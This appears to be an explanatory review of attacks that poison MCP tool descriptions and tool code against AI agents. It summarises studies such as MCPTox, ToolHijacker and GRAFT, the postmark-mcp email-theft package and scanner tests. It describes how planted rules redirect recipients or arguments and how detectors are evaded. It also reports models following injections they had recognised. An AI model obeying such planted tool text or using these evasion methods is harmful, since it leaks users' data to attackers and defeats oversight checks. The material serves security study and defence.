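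In every pattern, a legitimate tool does the damage, and the attack works even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a call to a familiar tool attracts less suspicion, and because a host might deny a new tool the permissions that an established one has.

The altered-argument pattern applies easily to the office assistant. Suppose the description of `clean_text` includes a rule that all outgoing summaries must go through its developer's address for a formatting check. The user asks for a summary of the quarterly report, to be emailed to Ann. The report is already tidy, so the model never calls `clean_text`. It reads the report, writes the summary and calls `send_email` with the developer's address instead of Ann's. The email tool works as its maker intended and sends the summary to the developer.

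In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the attacker has written part of Mₜ, which changed one argument of aₜ, while h remains honest. The user asked for an email and the agent sent one, so a record of which tools ran would look normal, and only the recipient's address shows the attack.

### What MCPTox measured

Wang and colleagues placed the poisoned description beside the descriptions of a server's legitimate tools, gave the model the user's request, and recorded which tool it tried to call and with what arguments. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to perform the harmful action. They did not check whether the call caused any real damage. This matters little when the attack changes an email address, because the call itself would send the message to the attacker. But when the model reads a private key, the key has only entered the model's context,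 and the attacker would still need a way to get it out.

Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, though a few, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are older. The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 model configurations, which include some models twice with different settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 70.9%. Altered arguments worked best, at 46.7% on average, and the implicit trigger worst, at 26.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is hard to notice because the call still matches what the user wanted.

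Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model carried out the user's request as if the planted rule were not there. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but an attacker who also wrote the tool's code might still benefit.

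When Wang and colleagues put one of two standard attention-grabbing phrases in front of the planted instruction, the average success rate rose by only 2.0 or 2.6 percentage points, depending on the phrase. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the phrases reduced the success rate for altered arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%.

### Why attacks on tool outputs fail in descriptions

An instruction that works in a web page or an email may not work in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that hides instructions in what tools return, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases when the model reasoned before answering and in none when it did not. MCPTox's own descriptions succeeded against the same model in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.0% without.

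Their explanation is that an effective poisoned description needs three parts: a condition that says when to act, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. InjecAgent's texts contain only the action. That can be enough in a tool's output, which is the newest text in the context and what the model is about to respond to. In a description, the same sentence is one of many general statements about tools, and nothing in the user's request triggers it.

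The explanation is plausible and fits Invariant Labs' email attack, in which the planted rule applied whenever the user sent a message. But the comparison used one small model, and the two sets of texts differ in more than their triggers. A better test would have added only a trigger condition to InjecAgent's texts. Still, the result shows that we can't assume success rates from AgentDojo or the public competition, where the attacker's text arrives during the task, also apply to tool descriptions.

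### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes with an optional reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Qwen3 model, by number of parameters | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
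|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate for every one of these models by between 22 and 35 percentage points. Size had a less regular effect. The 14-billion model resisted better than the 8-billion one, and the largest better than the 32-billion one. The largest model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, and when it is ranked by that number, attacks succeed more often as size increases, except on the smallest model. This is some evidence for an effect of size, but it comes from only four models in one family. Comparisons between families are no clearer. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%) than against GPT-4o-mini (61.8%), although Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the more capable model.

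In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same claim, which they call the "Paradox of Capability". They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 five times on each of 32 cases, and counted an attack as successful only if it left physical evidence in an isolated test environment, such as a new file or a network request. Success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o, far higher than in MCPTox. The agents usually completed the user's task too, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

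These results support the paradox less well than Liu and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable model, but it is older than Claude 4 Sonnet, against which attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time. Most success rates were also above 80%, which leaves little room for a trend. More usefully, they observe that the weakest performer, Qwen3 32B, sometimes "failed safely" because it could not manage the several steps that the attack required. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model recognised the attack, overlooked it, or tried to obey and failed.

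### The b3 benchmark

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark, b3, tests the model at the core of an agent at a single moment. The model receives the full context it would have at that moment, with an attack inserted, and produces one response. A program then scores the response from 0 to 1 for how fully it achieves the attacker's aim.

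The ten scenarios each have three levels of defence. In the tool-poisoning scenario, a user has installed a third-party weather tool and asks for the weekend forecast in Rome. The attacker uses the tool's description to try to make the model copy the user's chat history into a field of the tool call. Other scenarios involve poisoned documents and web pages, and in four the attacker is the user and types directly into the chat.

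Bazinska and colleagues turned the scenarios into a game to collect attacks. The 947 recruited players each attacked one of seven models, saw a score after every attempt, and could try again. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models, kept the 210 strongest, and used these to test 34 models.

Most of the models that could be tested with and without reasoning were more secure with it. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off, and only modestly more secure when it was on. More capable models tended to be more secure, but GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which had the highest capability scores, ranked 8th and 14th for security. Bazinska and colleagues point out that their result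 on reasoning contradicts the result of Gray Swan's first broad contest.

Several differences between the two benchmarks could explain this disagreement. MCPTox consists entirely of poisoned descriptions, but only one in ten b3 scenarios uses them, so we can infer little about them from b3's overall ranking. MCPTox's attacks follow templates, and the model must connect a general rule about file operations or emails with a request that does not mention the rule. People wrote b3's attacks for specific scenarios and revised them until they worked. MCPTox also compares reasoning modes within a single family of models, while b3's comparison covers several, most of them newer.

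The MCPTox and b3 results may differ because reasoning can both help and hinder an attack. It helps a model notice that a planted rule applies to the current request and follow it correctly, but it also helps the model notice that the rule is unrelated to what the user wants. In MCPTox, models refused so rarely that the first effect may have outweighed the second. In b3, the attacks had already proved strong, so extra reasoning had less room to make them more effective and more opportunity to detect them. Neither benchmark tested this explanation directly.

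### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models allow a better test of whether capability and susceptibility rise together. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models. They connected each model through 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build hosts, and let the tool calls actually run. Each agent had an honest server with tools for files and web requests, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. They also ran a web server that acted as the attacker's, so they could see what arrived.

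The attacker controls everything the hostile server sends, including tool outputs, but 26 of the 45 scenarios use the tool's description. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, and direct tool poisoning succeeded 27.2% of the time. Success rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
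| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models are both its most capable and its hardest to fool, so greater capability does not always make an agent more vulnerable. They also refuse explicitly. Opus 4.8 did so in 223 of 530 attempts, whereas no model in MCPTox refused even 3% of the time. Mistral's models became easier to fool, with the attack success rate doubling from Large 2 to Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a developer's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. That seems the most reasonable reading of the table, although they did not measure investment.

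Recognising an attack does not always prevent it. In four of the ten attempts that succeeded against Sonnet 5, the model identified the instruction as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

Shaikh and Montaruli's 3.6% attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 needs more caution, because MCPTox's attacks succeeded against a model of that name 70.9% of the time. The model may have resisted these attacks, or it may have been poor at operating real tools through these frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the models completed the user's task without an attack, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

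An attack counted as successful if the agent sent a call aimed at the attacker, tried to read the planted file at the attacker's instruction, or contacted the attacker's web server. The secret reached that server in only 255 cases, about 2.8% of the attempts that produced a verdict. This stricter figure understates what a real attacker would obtain, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent passed the attacker's address to a tool on the hostile server, which in this experiment was a dummy that sent nothing on. A real hostile server would have received whatever the call contained.

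The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 frameworks had overall success rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the 12 deliberately checked descriptions for hostile instructions before passing them to the model. A developer who builds on one of them without adding a check therefore depends largely on the model's judgment.

The low rates for the best models apply to a fixed set of attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and used the same scenarios for every model. They acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. An attacker could instead optimise a description automatically against a specific model, or change it after the user has approved the tool.

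*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) gives a second comparison across model generations, measuring how often agents called a malicious tool offered by a web page. Attacks that relied on the wording of a description were mostly less effective against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than against the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate of one such attack fell from 35% to 17%. Another never worked on Opus 4.6 but succeeded 72% of the time against Gemini. Two attacks that exploited how pages register tools, rather than persuasive wording, still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against the newer models. An attacker who wrote the tool's code needs only to get it called, though a call is of limited use to someone who controls only the description.

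## Tuning a tool's text without access to the model

MCPTox used the same poisoned descriptions against every model. An attacker can do better by repeatedly rewording a description and keeping whichever version scores higher. The score should measure how the victim's agent would react, but the attacker can't observe that agent, so they need something else to test on. What they can use depends on what they know about the model.

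| What the attacker knows | How they can score a draft |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model, and they cannot query it | Try the draft on any model they can run or rent |
| What kind of model it is | Practise on a close relative |
| Which model it is, and they can query it | Try the draft on the same model and read the replies |
| The model's weights | Run a copy, and calculate which change of wording would make the desired reply more likely |

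The last row applies only to models with published weights. Even an attacker who has the weights may not know the rest of the context, such as what the user will ask or which other tools the agent has.

### Being found and being chosen

The office assistant has four tools, so its host can put all their descriptions in the context. A host with thousands of tools may search its library first and give the model only the closest matches. An attacker who poisons a description then can't be certain that it will reach the model.

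*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack designed for this setting. The attacker publishes one malicious tool on an open platform and picks a task, such as checking the weather. The attacker wants agents to choose the tool for that task however the user words the request. Being chosen does no damage by itself, but it lets the attacker's code run and receive the user's data.

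Such an agent picks a tool in two steps. First, a retriever model converts the user's request and every entry in the library into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the k entries closest to the request. The language model then reads those entries and chooses one. Shi and colleagues therefore split the malicious description into two parts. One resembles users' requests, so that the retriever returns the description, and the other influences the language model's choice.

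Their attacker cannot see the library, does not know k, and can query neither the retriever nor the language model. The attacker knows only the task and the platform's public rules for writing an entry, and so builds a small replica of the target from invented requests, invented rival tools and substitute models. The best entry is the one that wins most often in the replica:

> maximise over d: (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ f′(qᵢ, Topₖ(qᵢ, D′ ∪ {d})) = d ]

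Here d is the malicious entry, q₁ to qₘ are the invented requests, and D′ is the invented library. Topₖ returns the k entries closest to a request, and f′ is the substitute for the victim's model f. The bracket equals 1 if the substitute chooses d and 0 otherwise. For example, if the developer of `clean_text` invents five requests for tidying a document and the substitute picks `clean_text` for four of them, that draft scores 0.8.

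Shi and colleagues used two methods to search for text that scores well on a substitute model. In the first, another language model repeatedly rewords the part of the text that influences the choice of tool, and the search keeps the versions that the substitute picks most often. This requires only the substitute's answers. The second uses the substitute's weights to calculate which words to swap, with a penalty for text that reads unnaturally.

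### What ToolHijacker achieved

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two tool libraries, MetaTool (199 honest tools) and ToolBench (9,650). For each library, they chose seven tasks and wrote 100 versions of each task's request. The rewording search used Llama 3.3 70B as the substitute for the target model, and the word-swapping search used the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The target models chose the malicious tool between 79% and 100% of the time on MetaTool, but ToolBench was harder to attack.

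| Target model | Success on ToolBench, rewording | Success on ToolBench, word-swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.4% |

A single malicious entry among nearly 10,000 reached the top five for at least 95% of requests. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates show how exposed that generation was but are weak evidence about current models.

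Shi and colleagues also tested the two parts of the description separately, on one task with GPT-4o as the target. With both parts from the rewording search, the agent chose the malicious tool 99% of the time. With only the part meant for the retriever, the tool always reached the model, but the model chose it only 5% of the time. With only the part meant for the model, the retriever returned the tool 65% of the time and the agent chose it 63% of the time, so GPT-4o picked it nearly every time it saw it.

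Much of the benefit of tuning seems to come from getting the retriever to return the tool. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 31 kinds of attack on MCP agents and reports results for 27 of them, using untuned, hand-written text. When a description merely praised the malicious tool as the best option, the agent preferred it in 50% to 90% of ten runs, depending on which of four honest tools it competed with. Claiming that the honest tool was out of date worked in 80% to 100% of runs. By contrast, none of the five hand-written attacks that Shi and colleagues tried on GPT-4o succeeded more than 33% of the time, mainly because the retriever seldom returned them. The *MCPXKIT* figures need some caution because the paper does not name the model or give a rate without the persuasive text. An agent choosing at random between two equivalent tools would pick the malicious one half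 the time.

Other researchers have tuned tool descriptions to attract calls. *ToolFlood* (2026) summarises one such method, the Attractive Metadata Attack, which repeatedly adjusts harmless-looking descriptions until agents call the tool more often and give it private data.

### Choosing what the model fills in

An attacker who wrote both the tool's code and its description only needs to get the model to call the tool, but an attacker who controls only the description must gain something from the call itself, for instance by choosing the arguments the model passes.

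In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) present GRAFT, a method that works without access to the model. It makes small edits to an ordinary tool description so that the agent calls the tool with a value the attacker chose. The tool's code and argument list don't change. Suppose `clean_text` has an argument `save_to`, which names the folder for the tidied copy, and the attacker wants every copy to go to a folder that outsiders can read. If the user asks the assistant to tidy a report without naming a folder, the model has to fill one in based on the description.

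GRAFT's attacker knows what the tool does, its arguments and the descriptions the agent sees. They may also query an agent while they work, but they never see the real users' requests. A language model invents plausible ones instead. The objective, with f again standing for the model, is

> d* = the d′ in 𝒟 that maximises (1/|Q̃|) Σ 1[ f(q, d′) calls t with k = v ], summed over q in Q̃

GRAFT looks for the description d′ that most often makes the agent call tool t with the attacker's value v for argument k. Q̃ is the set of invented requests, and |Q̃| is their number. GRAFT searches only 𝒟, the set of descriptions that read naturally and still explain what the tool does. If the attacker wants to control several arguments, a call counts only when all of them match the attacker's values.

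The search starts from the tool's honest description, or from versions with a sentence or two added, and changes the words most closely related to the argument. The agent's replies then guide the next edit, since a draft that makes the agent call the wrong tool needs a different correction from one that gets the intended tool called but leaves the user's value in place. This feedback matters a great deal, because simple rewriting without GRAFT's components succeeded in only 16.7% of cases on one benchmark and 12.0% on another. A successful description took about 1,227 calls to a language model, which cost a few cents at the lowest price Dai and colleagues quote.

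### How well GRAFT worked

Dai and colleagues tested GRAFT on eight models and three benchmarks, with requests the search had not used. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made the call with the attacker's value and none of five detectors flagged the description.

| Target model | MSB (16 cases) | MCP-SafetyBench (18 cases) | MCPTox (75 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 77.8% | 62.7% |
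| Qwen3.8 27B | 93.8% | 100% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 87.5% | 72.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 100% | 72.2% | 59.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 100% | 88.9% | 56.0% |

GRAFT's average success rate on MSB (MCP Security Bench) is 95.32%, with descriptions of about 70 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The attack succeeded in every MSB case even against the two SecAlign models, whose training is supposed to make them resist prompt injection. But MSB supplied only 16 cases, so a single case changes a model's rate by about six percentage points. The tests also included no Claude model, although Anthropic's newest models were the hardest to fool in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Because GRAFT's attacker may query an agent, these rates show what an attacker can achieve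 with feedback, and do not establish that a description tuned on one model works on another.

MSB's requests leave the value open, as in the `save_to` example, whereas MCPTox's users name the value they want. Dai and colleagues think this explains the lower success rates on MCPTox, where the description must override the user's choice. This is probably only part of the reason, because without detectors GRAFT succeeded against Qwen3.8 27B in 88.0% of MCPTox cases, not far below its 93.8% on MSB. Adding the detectors lowered the MCPTox rate by another 16 points and left the MSB rate unchanged.

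Some rival methods depend on longer text, including Climbing the Hill (CTH), which trains a language model to write injections. Dai and colleagues report that CTH's success rate on MSB drops from 81.2% to 31% when its descriptions have to be about as short as GRAFT's. That comparison exaggerates the effect of length. Both figures appear to come from Qwen3.8 27B alone, and only the second accounts for the detectors. With detectors included both times, the rate for that model falls from 68.8% to 31%, and the average over all eight models falls from 72.7% to 45.5%. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the shorter text did better, at 88% compared with 68.8%. The cap was also much tighter than the one real limit that Dai and colleagues describe, OpenAI's 1,024 characters, or about 250 tokens.

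### How close the substitute must be

*ToolFlood* argues that attacks such as ToolHijacker still depend partly on the model, even though they need no access to the target, because a poorly matched substitute can lower the success rate. Shi and colleagues' own results support this for the word-swapping search. Text tuned on Llama 2 7B succeeded 95% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B but only 34% against Llama 3 70B, an earlier version of the same size. An attacker who guesses the model family correctly may still get the version wrong. The rewording search was less sensitive to the choice of substitute. With each of eight substitutes, its success rate averaged at least 94% across the eight targets, though on a single task.

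Full knowledge of the victim model's weights may help an attacker less than one would expect. The closest evidence comes from the word-swapping attack on Llama 3 8B, which used that same model as its substitute. It succeeded 96.0% of the time on ToolBench, compared with 77.9% for the rewording search. But word-swapping also beat rewording by 14 percentage points against Llama 3 70B, whose weights it did not use, and it did as well against Llama 3.3 70B as against Llama 3 8B. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the search method, which needs the weights of some model but not necessarily the victim's.

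In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a second reason to doubt that the substitute model must closely match the target. Using Qwen3 32B as the substitute, they tuned descriptions for MCPTox's implicit-trigger pattern, in which the agent misuses a legitimate tool. Compared with MCPTox's hand-written descriptions, the tuned ones raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 48.2% to 84.2%, but barely changed it against DeepSeek-R1 (66.0% to 66.7%). Across 12 model settings, the tuned descriptions succeeded between 7.4% and 84.2% of the time. Against Qwen3 32B itself, they succeeded in 69.9% of cases when the model reasoned first and 28.8% when it did not. Against o1-mini, which was not used in the tuning, they succeeded in 82.9%. In these tests, the target's own vulnerability affected success more than its similarity to the substitute.

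Li and colleagues then tried o1-mini as the substitute, and results became worse against most targets. The rate against GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 72.5% to 61.7%. They explain that drafts succeeded against o1-mini too early, so the search stopped before it found wording that worked widely. This suggests that a substitute should be hard to fool, whatever its general ability. The public competition supports this, since attacks collected from the weak Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker without a robust substitute may have to query a robust target directly.

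Comparisons between the methods should also account for how many model calls each one uses. Dai and colleagues rebuilt MCP-ITP from its published description and changed its goal to altering arguments. Their version averaged 70.9% on MSB, against 93.8% for GRAFT on the same six models, but it used only about 52 model calls per successful description, a small fraction of GRAFT's total.

### What the attacker still has to guess

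Text tuned on too few practice requests works only for those requests. ToolHijacker's word-swapping search succeeded 32% of the time with one invented request and 98% with seven. The rewording search succeeded at least 92% of the time even with one. GRAFT's success rate on MCP-SafetyBench was 61.1% with one practice request and 100% with five. AttackMove, another method that Dai and colleagues tested, succeeded on 82% to 100% of its practice requests but did much worse on new ones.

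These experiments probably understate the loss. Dai and colleagues tested on requests that had not been used in the search, but those requests were also synthetic. Real users may leave out details, combine several jobs in one message or refer to earlier conversations, and an attacker's invented requests may cover none of this.

The attacker must also guess which honest tools the entry will compete with. MetaTool had four or five honest tools that could do each task. When Shi and colleagues tuned an entry against only one rival, its success rate fell as the search returned more of the honest tools, by 16% for rewording and 50% for word-swapping. Publishing two entries that both promoted the same malicious tool kept the rate close to 100%.

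MCP-ITP's attacker must know the other tools more exactly, because the description has to direct the agent to a particular powerful tool. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can inspect the honest server's tools beforehand. That is realistic for a popular public server, but the attack fails if the user hasn't installed the targeted tool.

The host's settings make a smaller difference. GRAFT succeeded in 88.0% of MCPTox cases when the model always gave its most probable reply, and in 83.6% on average when the replies varied at random.

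### Getting past inspection

A tool's description may have to get past a scanner, a marketplace's reviewers and the user before it can influence the agent, whereas a web page only has to influence the agent that reads it.

Shi and colleagues tried two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that retrain a model to ignore instructions embedded in data. The retrained models still chose the malicious tool 87% to 99.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues also tested three detectors. One checks whether a text stops a model from following a simple test instruction, and it missed every malicious entry. The other two look for improbable wording. On MetaTool, the better of them caught three of the seven entries tuned by word-swapping, but only one of the seven tuned by rewording. Seven entries are too few for a reliable detection rate. The failures are easy to explain, though, because the entries describe a tool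 that does what the user wants and contain no command that conflicts with the request. By Siu and colleagues' criteria, calling such a tool serves the user's objective. Honest developers also write descriptions to get their tools chosen, so a filter strict enough to stop ToolHijacker might reject ordinary promotion too.

GRAFT poses a similar problem because it presents the attacker's value as part of the tool's documentation. In tests on Qwen3.8 27B, the five detectors together flagged none of GRAFT's descriptions on MSB or MCP-SafetyBench and 18.7% on MCPTox. Dai and colleagues had more success when they trained the model on GRAFT's output, which cut the attack's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8%. However, the retrained model chose the right tool in 78.0% of harmless cases, down from 93.3%.

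An attacker can include a detector in the search, but must guess which one the victim uses. MCP-ITP subtracts points from a draft's score if the detector used in the search flags it, and the penalty equals half the number of invented requests. Detection rates for the finished descriptions still ranged from 0.3% to 31.4%, depending on the scanning method and the model that ran it. AttackMove tuned its descriptions against PromptGuard, which then flagged only 1.3% of the MCPTox ones. A scanner from the security firm Snyk, which was not used in the tuning, flagged 42.7%.

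GRAFT's text may still be detectable by its length. It uses 70 tokens, far fewer than the hundreds in CTH, but Dai and colleagues' figures imply a median of only about eight for honest descriptions. GRAFT's text would fit within a fixed limit such as OpenAI's. A reviewer might do better by comparing a new tool with the one it imitates, since the attacker in this threat model can copy a public tool whose original description anyone can read.

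## The attacker writes the tool's code: postmark-mcp

In September 2025 somebody copied a public email tool and put an attack in its code but not in its description. The tool, postmark-mcp, is an MCP server that lets an agent send email through a company's account with Postmark, a service companies use for messages such as receipts and password resets. Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, had published the server on GitHub but not on npm, a public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. An npm user called phanpak released the copy there under the same name.

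### Fifteen honest versions and one added line

Phanpak uploaded the package on September 15, according to The Hacker News. The security firm Koi, which discovered the theft, counts 15 versions that worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line to the function that sends email. The line blind-copied each message to a mailbox that Koi links to the publisher, so the intended recipient could not see that a copy had been sent. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and finds no other notable change. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public register of malicious packages, also dates the theft to 1.0.16.

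The publisher did not answer Koi's request for an explanation but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept forwarding mail until users removed them. Postmark said that it had no part in the package, that it had not published any MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its own service was unaffected.

The benign versions of postmark-mcp all came out within about two days. This does not fit Koi's account, which presents the case as a betrayal of slowly earned trust and warns that a tool can behave well for months before turning malicious. Users more likely trusted the Postmark name, and perhaps the publisher's GitHub profile, which showed a real developer with real projects. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that anyone who had taken the server from Postmark's own GitHub page would have been safe.

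### How much mail the publisher received

Nobody has published a count of the stolen messages. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 a day. It reports 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that a fifth of them were in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and guesses that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Each step is uncertain. Koi counts each active download as a separate organisation, but one organisation can download a package several times. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, so the weekly figure describes little more than a single week. Some of those downloads were of versions that did not steal email.

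The package had two functions for sending mail, one for free text and one for templates. In the code of version 1.0.18 that Snyk published, only the free-text function contains the extra line, so the claim that the tool copied every email is also too strong. Companies that sent password resets from a template would not have leaked them this way.

### The model made the right call

Suppose the office assistant sends mail through this package, and the user again asks it to send Ann a summary of the quarterly report. The model reads the tool's definition, which has arguments for the recipient, the subject and the text, but none for blind copies. It fills in Ann's address and the summary. The code adds the publisher's address and passes the message to Postmark, which delivers it to both addresses. The tool returns an accurate confirmation with a message number, Ann's address and the subject line.

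In Siu and colleagues' notation, aₜ was correct and the harm lay entirely in h. Nobody told the model to copy mail to a stranger, although Koi writes that an assistant will do so on a tool's instructions. Because the model's call was correct, the theft is harder to notice than the email attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which a poisoned description made the model put the attacker's address in the call. A user who read the full call in that attack could have seen the wrong recipient, whereas a confirmation dialog and a log of tool calls for postmark-mcp would both show only Ann. The evidence was in the package's source code and in Postmark's delivery record, which is where Snyk advised users to look.

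*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the model matters when the attacker writes the tool's code. Zhao and colleagues built a server for each of 12 kinds of attack and tried each server 15 times with up to ten combinations of host and model, including Claude Opus 4 in Claude Desktop and OpenAI's o3 in Cursor. Harmful code inside a tool succeeded every time. Poisoned descriptions succeeded 89.3% of the time on average, but the result could depend on the host. Against GPT-4o, they always worked in one host and never in Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues gave the first host Cursor's system prompt, the success rate there fell from 100% to 6.7%. Changing the prompt couldn't have had that effect on harmful code, which doesn't need to persuade the model of anything once the model has called the tool. The code's 100% success rate was therefore close to certain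 from the start. Zhao and colleagues also tested each server on its own, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would choose the malicious tool over an honest rival.

### Three conditions for an attack

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies hostile tool code in general. It lists three conditions for a complete attack: a user installs the tool, an agent selects it for a task, and the tool's code contains harmful behaviour. Earlier work such as ToolHijacker focused on the second condition.

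The publisher of postmark-mcp met the first condition by borrowing a name. Users seem poorly equipped to resist this. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies by Song and colleagues in which people widely had trouble recognising malicious servers. The second condition required no effort, because an agent with one mail tool and a message to send will use that tool. The publisher met the third condition with one line of code.

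The second condition is not always necessary. Zhao and colleagues note that a server installed on the user's machine runs some code as soon as it starts, before the model sees any of its tools. Most hosts start every configured server automatically, so harmful start-up code runs each time the user opens the application. Some installation instructions also tell the host to fetch the newest version at every launch, so a user who had read all of version 1.0.15 could have been running 1.0.16 two days later without agreeing to anything. Kan and colleagues tested such malicious updates in a controlled experiment.

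### Thirteen harmful behaviours

Hu and colleagues classify what such code might do by the property it damages. Confidentiality means private data stays private, integrity means data and programs stay as their owner left them, and availability means the system keeps working.

| Property | Behaviours | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Send the tool's inputs to the attacker; save them in a local file for later; send the user's files to the attacker; search for stored credentials; use those credentials | `clean_text` tidies the quarterly report and also sends it to the developer's server |
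| Integrity | Insert false records into the agent's memory or documents; delete files; delete database records; download a hostile program | `clean_text` adds a note to the assistant's memory that Ann has a new address |
| Availability | Occupy the processor; occupy the graphics processor; delay the reply; encrypt the agent's files | `clean_text` waits several minutes before it returns each document |

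The postmark-mcp theft is an example of the first behaviour in the list. The memory example shows that an attack by the direct route can still depend on the model. The tool's code writes the false note on its own, but the note does harm only when the model later reads it and mails Ann's summary to the wrong person.

The list leaves out a tool that simply gives wrong answers, such as a version of `clean_text` that changes a figure in the report. Hu and colleagues say they chose representative behaviours and did not try to cover everything.

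### What the code can reach

Hu and colleagues write that a tool running on the user's machine usually inherits the agent's access to the file system. That access can include the agent's memory, its reference documents and its credentials, which developers often keep in a plain text file named `.env`. The postmark-mcp server had to load the key to its user's Postmark account to send mail. The publisher could have taken that key as well, but the code that Snyk printed sends it only to Postmark.

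A tool normally receives only the arguments in its own call, not the rest of the conversation. `clean_text` receives the quarterly report, but not the user's request for a summary or the fact that the summary is for Ann. A developer who wants more can ask for it in the tool's description, for example by adding an argument for "background to the task", though the model may not fill it in. If the host saves conversations to disk, the tool's code may be able to read them directly.

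A tool that runs on the supplier's own computers has no access to the user's disk, so it can steal only what the agent sends it. For `clean_text`, that is still every document the agent asks it to tidy. The user also cannot inspect the tool's code.

### What scanners catch

A marketplace could examine tools before it lists them. To find out how well this would work, Hu and colleagues had language models write many malicious tools. Their system runs each candidate in a closed test environment and keeps it only if the harmful behaviour occurs and its structure is not too close to that of an earlier tool. Safety training did not stop the models from complying. The average cost ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 cents per tool across four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

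This produced 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour, that do only the harmful task. Hu and colleagues then inserted such code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces, keeping the tools' normal functions. They ran 130 of the modified tools by hand, and all of them did both the advertised task and the harmful one. Another 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as the benign comparison.

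They tried six scanners. VirusTotal passes a file to dozens of antivirus products. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group, are made for agent tools and use a language model to read a tool's code and description. The figures below are averages over the 13 behaviours, except the false-alarm figures, which are averages over all the honest repositories.

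| Scanner | Standalone tools missed | Embedded tools missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
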